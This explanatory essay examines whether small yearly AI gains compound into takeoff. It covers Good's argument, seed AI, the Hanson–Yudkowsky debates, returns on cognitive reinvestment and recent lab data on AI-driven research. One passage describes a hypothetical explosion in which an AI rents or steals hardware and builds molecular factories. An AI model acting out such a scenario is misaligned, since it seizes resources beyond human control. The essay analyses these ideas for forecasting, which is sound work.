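# Do small yearly gains in artificial intelligence add up to takeoff? Learning curves and compounding returns

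## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

In recursive self-improvement, artificial intelligence helps build better artificial intelligence, which then helps build the next version. Writers on computing have discussed the idea since the 1960s, and in 2026 leading AI companies began to publish figures on how much of their research their models do. The dispute is mostly about speed. Some researchers expect the loop to turn modest gains into a sudden rise in ability. Others expect each gain to be harder to achieve than the last, so that progress stays gradual or levels off.

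Suppose that an AI system improves by 5 percent a year, and that skill at AI research is among the things that improve, so a slightly better researcher does the next year's work. We can't tell from the 5 percent figure alone whether progress will stay gradual or run away. Three invented systems illustrate this. Each starts at a level of 100 and gains 5 percent in its first year. In the fading system, each year's percentage gain is four-fifths of the previous year's. In the steady system, it stays at 5 percent. In the accelerating system, it is one-fifth larger than the previous year's.

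| Years elapsed | Fading | Steady | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 113 | 116 | 119 |
| 10 | 125 | 163 | 333 |
| 20 | 128 | 265 | about 95,000 |

After three years the systems are so close that ordinary measurement error could hide the difference. After twenty, the fading system has almost stopped improving and the accelerating one is at roughly 950 times its starting level. The argument is about whether the percentage gain shrinks, holds or grows, and the example isolates that question, although no real system would follow such a tidy rule for two decades.

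### The basic terms

A gain is an improvement in a system, stated as a percentage of the system's present level on a named measure. The choice of measure can change the answer considerably. *When AI builds itself*, a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives two figures for how much AI had raised its staff's output by the first half of 2026. Engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, while research staff in a poll estimated their output at around four times what it would have been without AI. Anthropic thinks the first figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain and expects the second is somewhat high too.

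A learning curve relates performance to practice, data, computing power or cumulative production. Its shape depends on what the horizontal axis measures. If a laboratory is buying computing power faster than before, performance may keep climbing over time even as it flattens when plotted against computing power.

Compounding is growth in which each gain applies to a level that already includes the earlier gains. The steady system adds 5 points in its first year and 5.25 in its second, so its line on a graph bends upward. Acceleration here means a rising percentage growth rate. The steady system's rate is constant, so it is not accelerating in this sense, though many people would call the upward bend acceleration.

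Takeoff is a period in which AI ability rises far faster than before because AI drives its own improvement. Authors differ on how fast the rise must be. Some reserve "fast takeoff" for a rise that takes hours or weeks, and others would use "takeoff" for a change spread over years.

### Good's argument and the seed AI

The classic argument for takeoff comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever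 make, provided that it is docile. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote this condition in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, but many others omit it.

The first steps of Good's argument are hard to fault. If a machine beats people at everything intellectual, it also beats them at designing machines. But this doesn't establish that better machines lead to an explosion. Good did not show how much better each machine would be than its designer, or how long it would take to design, and a chain of ever smaller or slower improvements would also satisfy his premises. His timing was also off. The organism.earth collection *All quotes from Irving John Good* includes his forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

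Good started from a machine already superior to people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, asked what kind of system could reach that level by its own efforts, and coined the term seed AI for it. The term was in use by the end of the 1990s. Yudkowsky (1999), in the mailing-list post *Re: AI*, disputed another writer's comparison of seed AI with the evolution of life. His later definition, which the AI researcher Nathan Lambert quotes in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, is an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Yudkowsky added that self-improvement cannot make an unintelligent program intelligent, because it yields nothing until the system has some intelligence to apply to itself.

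Popular versions make stronger claims. LessWrong's wiki entry *Seed AI* describes a program that starts with minimal intelligence and rewrites its own source code, without human help, until it reaches or passes the human level. In Yudkowsky's own account, the programmers do nearly all the work in the early stages, and the system's contributions to itself are too small to matter much. He compared what might follow to a row of dominoes. He argued that we can learn little from the size of any single improvement, because the outcome depends on whether it triggers a second, and whether the second triggers a third.

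### Three kinds of improvement

Arguments about self-improving AI often go wrong because "the AI is getting better" can describe three different processes.

One is learning during training. A modern AI model is a large network of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them step by step until the model performs well. Improvement can be very quick. A Go-playing program from DeepMind passed human level after three days of games against itself. Yet the procedure that adjusted the weights was the same on the third day as on the first, and getting better at Go did not make the program any better at designing Go programs. A training curve is therefore weak evidence about takeoff, whether it is steep or flattening.

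Another kind of improvement is the field's progress from year to year, as new systems replace older ones. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes in March 2024. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of twelve hours. Human researchers, larger budgets and more chips all contributed to these gains, and a field can improve at a rapid compound rate even if its products do nothing to help improve it.

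The process that matters for takeoff is a system improving the process that improves it. Anthropic runs a small-scale test of the relevant skill on each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading these multiples as speedups of real training, since they depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. Still, better training code can help produce the next model, unlike better play at Go.

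Yudkowsky drew much the same distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. His example of the weak kind is human culture, in which knowledge has grown exponentially because existing knowledge makes new knowledge easier to acquire, while the brains acquiring it have stayed essentially the same. In the strong kind, the improver changes as well. He concluded that we can't infer from the record of human culture that a self-improving AI would grow even exponentially in its early stages, when it is still a weak improver, or that it would grow no faster than exponentially later on.

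### From a program rewriting itself to models working in a laboratory

Early writers pictured self-improvement as a programming task. A seed AI would read its own source code, find a poor algorithm, such as one for storing memories, write a better one and carry on with the improved version. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, still framed the subject as software that can improve itself, and analysed the computational limits on it.

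Today's models are poorly suited to this. Their abilities are stored in billions or trillions of weights that no programmer wrote, that nobody can read like a program, and that normally stay fixed after training. One recent experiment came close to the old picture. Xataka's *Richard Socher, CEO de Recursive y experto automejora recursiva*, an article on a Spanish technology site, describes how researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rewrite the weights of a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. But Astra was working on a different model, toward goals the researchers had chosen, and it recovered an ability that the small model already had but had been losing in loops of repetitive reasoning.

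The usual route is less direct. AI models write code, run experiments and analyse results inside a laboratory, which uses the results to train a new model. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. In one project, Claude-powered agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

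OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation as of mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, which may not match what a researcher produces in eight hours. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and people still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

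Sources differ on whether this already counts as recursive self-improvement. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute notes that people often reserve the term for full automation, with no human intervention, and calls the present situation AI R&D automation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of the feedback loop, applies the term whether AI does a small part of the work or all of it, and includes cases where the gains soon die out. The broader definition is better for a question about rates, because a loop in which people still do half the work already returns part of each gain to research. A definition that starts at full automation would also leave out the years in which a forecaster can still learn something in advance.

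The old question still applies despite the change of mechanism because it requires only that better AI produces more AI research and that more AI research produces better AI, not that a single program edits its own files. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* argues that the older vision captured something essential about the outcome but misunderstood how it would come about. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion.

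A seed AI might test a rewrite of its code within minutes, whereas a new model needs a training run, many chips and an organisation willing to pay for both. Lambert thinks this difference is decisive. He accepts that models are improving themselves, but argues that thousands of similar agents will tend to produce similar ideas, that optimising one test score is much easier than building a good all-round model, and that people will go on rationing computing power. He expects the trend to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code, but the company still expects compounding efficiency gains to continue with people directing the work. The two sides agree on most of the facts about what models can do now, but disagree about how much the remaining slow steps will slow the rest of the process.

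### The judgements a forecaster must make

A forecaster has to begin with how gains combine, which is also where the long-running dispute over many small improvements versus a few large ones starts. Ten separate improvements of 3 percent add up to about 34 percent if each multiplies the effect of the others, but to much less if they overlap or if a step that hasn't improved limits overall progress.

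The answer also depends on where the system is on its learning curve. Fast progress may continue for a long time, or the easy gains may be nearly over, and the two cases can look identical while progress is still fast. Lambert writes that "the bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential." A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then flattens. Anthropic concedes that its trends may turn out to be sigmoids, though it has not yet seen one start to flatten.

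Yearly gains in AI can compound for a long time, but they can lead to takeoff only if they help produce further gains. A model that designs better experiments may do a lot for AI research, while one that writes better poetry does nothing for it. If this feedback exists, the next question is how strong it is. Better researchers speed up discovery, but the remaining discoveries get harder to make, and the growth rate rises only if the first effect outweighs the second. Timing has to be judged separately, because even strong feedback has little effect while AI does a small share of the work, and because each round of feedback takes time.

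The last step is to check the answer against measurements, and some now exist. The research organisation METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. It is harder for outsiders to judge how much of that increase comes from feedback, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

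## The dispute over many small improvements and a few large ones

People argued about these judgements long before anyone had measurements to check them against. The most detailed early argument was in September and October 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people interested in future technology. Yudkowsky thought a seed AI would advance in sudden jumps. The economist Robin Hanson expected AI to improve as other things do, through many small steps over a long time. They argued again in 2008 and 2011 without settling the matter.

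A sudden takeoff of the kind Yudkowsky described depends on four premises, and evidence can count against each of them separately:

1. As the AI improves, its ability to find further improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them.
2. The AI can find those improvements itself and doesn't have to wait for inventions from the rest of the world.
3. No slow step, such as a long experiment or the construction of a chip factory, sets the pace.
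4. The improvements continue far past the human level before they run out.

None of the four mentions the size of a single improvement, although much of the 1998 argument was about size.

### Hanson's three claims and Yudkowsky's reply

The exchange began when Max More, another member of the list, doubted that human-level AI would lead immediately to drastically superintelligent thinkers. Yudkowsky answered with the idea of a "Transcend Point", beyond which each increase in the AI's intelligence makes its code efficient enough to produce another increase at least as large, or large enough to keep the process going.

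On 8 September Hanson asked what such estimates could be based on, if not on other cases of growing intelligence. He wrote that humanity had become vastly more intelligent over a hundred thousand years, if intelligence includes everything people know and can do. He drew three lessons from that record. First, smarter creatures can carry out any given improvement more easily, but they try the easy, valuable ones first, so the two effects work against each other. Second, growth is social, because a whole economy improves together. Third, easy big wins are very rare, so growth comes mainly from many small improvements. He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long stream of easy big wins when nothing else had.

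The point about easy wins bears on whether progress accelerates. The point about social growth is more about who gets ahead, since AI progress could become extremely fast and still be spread over thousands of firms. Hanson expected something like this. He doubted that one machine would overtake the world in weeks, but his *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998), announced three weeks later, presented a growth model in which machines that replace human labour could easily raise steady growth rates tenfold or more.

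Hanson's remark about small improvements gives the least reason to expect slow progress. In a selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), list member John Clark asked what would happen if progress took a billion small insights but the rate of discovering them rose astronomically. Hanson replied that he would first need to hear why the rate should rise so much, which is the right question and doesn't depend on the size of the steps.

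Yudkowsky rejected the historical analogies the same day, arguing that no intelligence in nature redesigns itself. Evolution shaped human brains, whereas a seed AI would redesign itself. He predicted "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks", with slow improvement only where people intervened or added computing power. In his view, an increase in intelligence either yields enough efficiency to keep self-improvement going or doesn't. He also disputed the history, saying that early modern humans, the Cro-Magnons, had appeared suddenly after ages of stability and that AI research consisted of a few big wins among many useless failures.

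Hanson, in *Singularity* (1998), proposed a test of the claim that half a dozen insights account for most progress in AI. If it were true, those insights should fit on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He argued that nobody can learn the field that way, so many small insights must matter. Yudkowsky replied that the central idea of general relativity fits in two sentences and still takes years to understand. He then wrote, in a few lines, most of the page Hanson had asked for. His entry for neural networks was to capture a pattern in many small, trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly.

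Neural networks became the basis of modern AI, so his list contained at least one very big success. But the idea was already decades old in 1998, and turning it into today's models took much faster chips, far more data and a long series of technical refinements. If a big idea needs hundreds of small ones before it has much effect, we can't judge how fast a field can move by counting only the big ones.

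The two also disagreed about Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko used its rules of thumb to improve those same rules. Hanson noted that Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that researchers had already found most of the big wins and now had to collect a great many small pieces of knowledge. Lenat was doing so in Cyc, a huge hand-built store of common sense. Yudkowsky replied that Lenat was wrong. A later retrospective, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, sides with Yudkowsky here because the most advanced AI systems don't need Cyc. But language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains more small pieces of knowledge than Lenat's team could have typed in. Cyc's failure is therefore much stronger evidence against collecting knowledge by hand than against an AI's need for that knowledge.

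Hanson also criticised an argument about computer hardware that Yudkowsky had published on the web. Chips were doubling in speed about every two years. Yudkowsky had written that if computers did the research, the next doubling would take one year, the one after it six months, and so on, until computing power became infinite. In the collection by Finney and colleagues, Hanson objects that doubling times had not shortened in proportion to the number of people doing hardware research, and that doubling the number of researchers next year would hardly halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the scenario only to illustrate positive feedback. Another member, Damien Sullivan, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He could see why this would produce exponential growth, but not why it would produce an explosion.

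### A list of ideas worth 10 percent each

By late September the two had moved on to equations. Yudkowsky (1998), in the forwarded message *AI big wins*, claimed that if an AI's rate of improvement depends on its own level, any reasonable formula gives a curve that is either flat or sharp. This is mathematically wrong. If the yearly increase equals the square root of the current level, an AI that starts at level 1 reaches 36 after ten years and about 2,600 after a hundred. Its growth never stops, but the percentage rate keeps falling.

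Hanson made the general point that growth is slower than exponential if extra intelligence raises the rate of improvement less than proportionally, and faster than exponential if it raises the rate more than proportionally. Faster-than-exponential growth is acceleration in the sense used here, though it "may still be very slow for a long time". He asked why this case was more realistic.

Even a growth formula that goes to infinity doesn't establish a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky had suggested that technology T might grow at a rate proportional to e^T, so that every advance multiplies the speed of the next. Hanson answered that substantial growth could still take centuries, depending on the constants. If the rate is a·e^(bT) per year and T starts at zero, the curve reaches infinity after 1/(ab) years. That is one year if both constants equal 1, but 200 years if a is 0.01 and b is 0.5.

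Yudkowsky's better argument concerned timescales. Brains and computers work at such different speeds, he wrote, that it would be "a remarkable coincidence" if a major jump looked like slow and steady improvement to human observers. He expected it to look flat or vertical. He allowed one exception, in which programmers could not work on things that happened on other timescales. That exception fits present conditions rather well. People choose the projects and set budgets by the quarter or the year, and a large training run takes weeks or months. A process with so many human steps naturally runs at a human pace. Yudkowsky's argument would be strong again if AI took over those steps.

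Hanson then proposed a model simple enough for anyone to calculate. At each moment the AI has a list of ideas for improving itself, with some indication of which are most promising. Each idea either fails completely or makes the AI 10 percent better. The AI evaluates ideas until it finds one that works, then implements it. As it improves, it implements any given idea faster, and it may evaluate ideas faster too. But it starts with the easiest and most promising ideas, so later it must go through more of them to find one that works, and each takes more work to implement.

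Hanson gave no figures, so the ones below are invented. The first success takes 100 days, each success makes the AI 10 percent better, and a 10 percent better AI does all the work 10 percent faster. After twenty successes, the AI is 6.7 times as good as it was at the start.

| Work needed for each new success, compared with the one before | Time for the 1st success | Time for the 21st success |
|---|---|---|
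| 5% more | 100 days | 39 days |
| 10% more | 100 days | 100 days |
| 15% more | 100 days | 243 days |

Every improvement in the table is equally small, yet progress speeds up in the top row, holds steady in the middle one and slows down in the bottom one. Each success makes the AI 10 percent faster, so progress speeds up if the work per success grows by less than 10 percent and slows down if it grows by more. This is the first of the four premises in numerical form. Progress can therefore accelerate through a long run of small gains or slow down despite a run of large ones.

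The result also depends on Hanson's "may". Suppose that half of the original 100 days went on tests that a better AI can't shorten. In the top row, the 21st success would then need about 152 days instead of 39, so progress would slow down despite the generous supply of ideas.

Yudkowsky welcomed Hanson's model as the kind of argument he had wanted to hear, but thought it described the wrong scale. He counted Hanson's whole cycle of finding and implementing ideas as a single increment. He argued that any given AI design would either reach its full potential in a few hours at most or get stuck in a run that needed centuries. In either case, the programmers would change the design and start it again. Optimising code was useful only if it freed computing power for more intelligence, since an optimising compiler run on itself doesn't produce faster compilers indefinitely.

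He argued that human progress is steady because human minds vary. A genius eventually appears among the many ordinary researchers, so no bottleneck lasts forever, but geniuses run out of ideas, so no breakthrough builds on itself for long. An AI has one level of intelligence, which Yudkowsky compared to a world where all physicists are equally intelligent. They would not discover Newton's physics until they were all as intelligent as Newton, and would not get beyond it until they were all as intelligent as Einstein. He also compared an AI to a climber whose arms grow longer with each rung of a ladder, quickly at first and then by less and less. A climber who can't reach the next rung after four tries will almost certainly not reach it on the sixteenth, and will be stuck there until a person helps.

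The ladder argument works only if the gains at each level come quickly and then fade quickly. Yudkowsky assumed they do, and asked whether Hanson preferred a different assumption. The argument also describes an AI working alone, while the laboratories of 2026 combine many models with many people and so have the variety that he thought kept human science steady. He had allowed for slow improvement wherever people intervene or add computing power, so the steady progress of recent years doesn't refute him. A fair test would hold the staff and computing power fixed and let AI do the research. If it kept producing improvements at an even pace for months, that would count against his argument.

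Hanson replied that the easiest-first argument also applies at the larger scale, since programmers have a list of possible changes to the basic design and try the best ones first. Yudkowsky answered that he meant the levels the AI pushes itself through. Each time its intelligence jumps, it can write a new list, and if it can't, the jump was too small and the AI has hit a bottleneck. He conceded that each list by itself probably behaves as Hanson said. Hanson granted that an AI could add ideas to its list and re-rank them. But he said scientists, companies and the other growing systems he had named could do the same, and this had rarely led to faster-than-exponential growth.

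By this point Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed that easy ideas run out, that better thinkers find new ones, and that the outcome depends on which happens faster. Yudkowsky had no measurement showing that new ideas would be found faster than the easy ones ran out, and Hanson relied on systems in which the researchers' basic thinking ability had hardly changed. It would be evidence against Hanson's position if equal gains took less and less time as AI did more of the research, without a matching increase in people or computing power.

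### Programs that ran out of steam

In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the computer scientist John Storrs Hall reviewed half a century of attempts to build self-improving programs and found that they had consistently failed. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, had listed self-improvement among the problems to study. The programs that followed either learned from experience within an area the programmer had defined, or were more general but had to be programmed with anything new.

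Lenat's AM, which searched for interesting mathematical concepts, and its successor Eurisko came closest to sustained self-improvement. Both appeared to work well at first, then stopped making progress. Genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and selection, stalled in a similar way because the space of possible programs grows too large to search. Many researchers concluded that unlimited self-improvement was impossible and called the belief in it the bootstrap fallacy.

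Hall accepted the record but questioned the generalisation. He asked whether there is a level of ability at which a learner can keep improving without limit, a property he called universality. A faster computer doesn't give a learner this property. A human-level program running a thousand times as fast could take a college course in ten minutes, but it might still be unable to learn anything that a person couldn't learn in a lifetime. Being able to build a mind equal to one's own isn't enough either, since people might create an AI as clever as themselves and get no further.

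Hall first set out the case against universality. Each animal species has a clear ceiling on what it can learn, and no chimpanzee will ever build an AI even at the level of a chimpanzee. People don't show runaway self-improvement either. In theory, too, any learner needs some bias about what kinds of pattern to expect, and a stronger bias lets it learn faster but limits what it can learn. A learner quick enough to be useful should therefore be too narrow to be universal.

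On the other side, Hall pointed out that evolution also searches a space that grows as its products become more complex. The reasoning applied to AM implies that evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. It didn't, so some method must keep the search manageable, and programmers might be able to copy it. He also thought the enormous gap between humans and chimpanzees, whose genes are nearly the same, must come from a difference in kind, and that a general ability to learn would be such a difference.

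Hall found an argument from science most convincing. An individual scientist forgets, ages, dies and can spend a career defending a mistaken theory. The scientific community overcomes these limits because its members have different biases, and eventually one of those biases fits the facts. Science as a whole has improved itself roughly exponentially, with no visible ceiling. Hall concluded that universality exists, but that an average human mind may fall just short of it. He expected any takeoff to be slower because AIs would have to reach the level of research scientists and form a community before unlimited feedback was possible.

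If Hall is right, the programs of the past could all have stalled and a future one could still keep improving. If there is a threshold, failures below it are very weak evidence about systems above it. But the same reasoning makes the theory hard to refute, since its defenders can say that any system that failed had not reached the threshold. It would count against Hall if a large and varied group of AI researchers, each as good as a human scientist, repeatedly ran out of useful ideas, or if a single system of ordinary ability kept improving without a community around it.

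One of Hall's forecasts has already failed. He expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was among the least developed parts of the field. Programming was instead one of the first skilled jobs that AI did well, and Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. Hall had offered the weakness of automatic programming as a reason not to worry about rapid self-improvement, and that reason no longer holds. His requirement of a community also looks easier to meet, since a laboratory can run thousands of copies of a model. But the copies may be too alike to correct each other's biases as scientists do, which is the doubt Lambert raised about similar agents.

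### Engelbart's laboratory and the 2008 debate

Ten years after the mailing-list exchange, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for a very rapid takeoff.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools that help improve one another, keep the results secret and emerge able to dominate most industries. He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email to a thousand computer professionals. The team understood what it was building far earlier than almost anyone else, and it worked for years on tools for improving its own tools. Yet its inventions did not make it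 radically productive, even at inventing, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that, besides a few key insights, a tool needs "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Engelbart's case is good evidence about tools that people use. Yudkowsky's explanation was that the feedback in Engelbart's laboratory was too weak. A better text editor helps an engineer a little, but this is only what Yudkowsky calls weak self-improvement, because the engineer's brain still does most of the inventing and stays the same. Natural selection had a similar limit, because the cats it produced did not improve natural selection. An AI that could rewrite itself would have no fixed part like the engineer's brain.

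Yudkowsky illustrated how feedback changes a growth curve with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow at constant speed, whose position over time is a straight line on a graph. If the speed were instead proportional to the distance already covered, the graph would be exponential. He claimed that fitting reasonable curves to the history of life and technology, then feeding the output back in this way, gives a result that is either flat or "FOOM". But the wheelbarrow example produces only steady compounding. The growth rate would rise only if the feedback were stronger than proportional, and the example gives no reason to expect that.

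People often asked Yudkowsky whether each further improvement might require exponentially more work. He answered that natural selection had acted on human ancestors with roughly constant strength, yet each step had not taken exponentially longer. If so, better brains were not getting much harder to find, at least up to the human level. This evidence is indirect, because evolution and engineers search in different ways, and an improvement that was easy for one may be hard for the other.

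Hanson tested the theory against history. He argued that if changes to the process of improvement matter most, the largest rises in growth rates should coincide with them. He listed five major events in the fossil record, from the first cells to the first multicellular animals, and thought that perhaps two fitted. The three great changes in human growth came with the first humans, farming and industry. Their effects on growth rates were of similar size, whereas Yudkowsky's theory seemed to predict that the first would have by far the largest effect. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help farmers.

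This is the most direct test either man proposed, but it is less decisive than it looks, because Hanson measured growth by population and resource use, while Yudkowsky was interested in the ability to produce designs that would almost never arise by chance. A change in brains might transform that ability long before it showed up in population figures. But Yudkowsky's opening post gives no figures for his measure, so nobody could check whether it fitted better.

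As the debate went on, it focused more on who would get ahead. Hanson listed the conditions under which one competitor leaves the others far behind. The gap should be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller if information leaks or competitors share standards. The number and size of improvements matter here because a company can keep one decisive idea secret for a while, but it can hardly invent ten thousand small ones by itself or stop the rest of the industry from finding most of them. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* summarizes his position that no AI team was likely to find a design innovation powerful enough to take it from tiny to dominant within a few weeks.

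That position assumes that improvements in AI are many, small and widely shared. It would be hard to defend if one laboratory kept its methods secret and continued to widen its lead over its rivals without a comparable advantage in chips or money. Fast progress across the whole industry would not be evidence against it.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, replaced the choice between flat and sharp with a quantity to estimate, the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI, or a population of AIs, puts mental work into better algorithms, faster processors or more hardware, and the return is how much more mental work it can do as a result. He called this return k, a symbol borrowed from the physics of nuclear chain reactions, and described three cases.

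If k is below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". On many computing problems, performance rises only with the logarithm of the work put in. Suppose that 1,000 units of work yield a gain of 6.91, the natural logarithm of 1,000. If the AI adds that gain to its original 1,000 units, the next gain is only 6.915, and further rounds add still less. In that case, a million artificial geniuses would accomplish little more than one and would not be worth building.

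If k is slightly above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades because people reinvest their discoveries, and AI would be one of many contributors to that process. Growth would speed up gradually as machines did more of the work. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the economy might come to double every one to twelve months.

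If k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, the result is an "intelligence explosion". The AI rewrites its software and rents or steals more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory. This case depends on the third premise, that there are no slow steps, as much as on high returns. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI becomes clever enough to work out the structure of proteins and uses them to build molecular factories. A specialised program, DeepMind's AlphaFold, largely solved the protein problem in 2020, without a general takeoff coming first. Yudkowsky had warned that any concrete scenario adds many extra assumptions.

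In its pure form, the fizzle now looks the least likely of the three. It implies that AI would not be worth using for most skilled mental work, but the leading laboratories already rely on AI for much of their own research and pay heavily for it. This doesn't show that k is above 1, because a system can be very useful to its makers and still contribute less to AI research than the next round of progress requires.

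The paper's main advance on the earlier debates was Yudkowsky's proposal that each side write down its curve for the returns on investment and say which historical observations would prove it wrong. He gave chess as an example. A given program's rating rises only linearly as its computing power grows exponentially, which seems to favour the fizzle. But chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than chess hardware, so a forecast based on hardware alone would have missed most of the progress.

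### Proportionality and sustained growth

The philosopher David Chalmers called the central premise the proportionality thesis. According to this thesis, among systems of a certain class, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems that they can design. Yudkowsky quotes it from Chalmers's 2012 reply to critics.

A numerical example shows why the word "proportionality" matters. Suppose people, at a level of 100, build an AI at 110. If the thesis holds, a designer who is 10 percent better can build systems that are 10 percent better, so the next AI reaches 121 and the one after it 133. Now suppose a designer who is 10 percent better can build systems that are only 5 percent better. The levels are then 110, 115.5 and 118.4, and they never get much beyond 121. Both series start with the same 10 percent gain and satisfy Good's premises.

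Under the thesis, each generation improves by the same percentage, so gains compound steadily. The growth rate rises over time only if the generations also get shorter or the percentage gains get larger. The thesis is also hard to test, because intelligence has no agreed scale on which "10 percent more" has a definite meaning. A test would have to replace intelligence with something countable, such as the amount of useful research a model completes on a fixed budget. If equal gains in that quantity led to smaller and smaller gains in the next model, that would be evidence against Chalmers's thesis.

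David Thorstad, another philosopher, disputed the assumption that such growth would last. *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) challenges the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. Thorstad argued that this requires rapid growth for a very long time, and that so strong a claim needs strong evidence. He gave several reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas get harder to find. A process with many necessary parts can't go much faster than its slowest part. Hardware runs into physical limits. And in several fields, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear improvements in performance.

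He mostly doubts the fourth premise, that improvement continues far past the human level. He would have to revise his view if the percentage growth rate kept rising through several generations of models while the supply of chips and researchers grew no faster than before. A doubling of research speed for a year or two would not refute it, and neither would the faster progress that METR estimated for Anthropic's models.

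His reasons are not equally strong. Harder ideas slow progress only if research ability doesn't keep up, which is the balance in Hanson's list. Physical limits guarantee that growth will end, but it could end far above the human level. The argument about linear improvement depends heavily on the choice of scale. In chess ratings, a 400-point advantage means odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point advantage about a hundred to one. The same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in odds, so we have to know which measure matters for AI research before we can infer diminishing returns from such a curve.

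## How small gains combine

"Five percent a year" can mean two things. If each year's gain is 5 percent of the original level, the gains add, and after 20 years the system is at 2.0 times its starting level. If each gain is 5 percent of the level already reached, the gains compound, and the result is 2.65 times. At 10 percent a year, the two results are 3.0 and 6.7 times. In general, n gains of size g multiply the starting level by 1 + ng if they add and by (1 + g)^n if they compound. After only five years at 5 percent, the results are still close, at 1.25 times for adding and 1.28 for compounding.

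Steady compounding is not takeoff, however large the total gain, because the growth rate stays constant. At 5 percent a year, a system doubles every 14.2 years, and the tenth doubling takes as long as the first.

*Why AI may not foom*, an essay from the LessWrong forum, estimates how slowly gains could compound even for a machine as capable as the whole field of AI research. The essay supposes that AI reaches that level in 2080, after 80 years of work. If the machine then adds one year's worth of research per year to the original 80, its software improves by about 1.3 percent a year and takes more than half a century to double. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on measuring software in years of research. A more useful measure is the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. METR (2026) cites two analyses in which training efficiency improved by about 1.6 to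 1.7 times a year. An AI that kept up that pace without accelerating it would double its efficiency about every 17 months.

### How long each round takes

How fast small gains add up depends on how long each one takes as well as on its size. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one split that cause another. In the first self-sustaining reaction k was 1.0006, so each generation of neutrons was 0.06 percent larger than the one before. At that rate, doubling takes ln 2 / ln 1.0006, or about 1,155 generations. The pile doubled its output in two minutes because a generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. According to *The Tale of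 Chicago Pile-1*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the team let the reaction run for 28 minutes, enough for fourteen doublings, or a rise of about 16,000-fold. If each generation had lasted a year, a single doubling would have taken more than a thousand years.

| Gain per round | Rounds to double | Time to double if a round takes a day | If it takes a month | If it takes a year |
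|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 1,155 | 3.2 years | 96 years | 1,155 years |
| 1% | 70 | 70 days | 5.8 years | 70 years |
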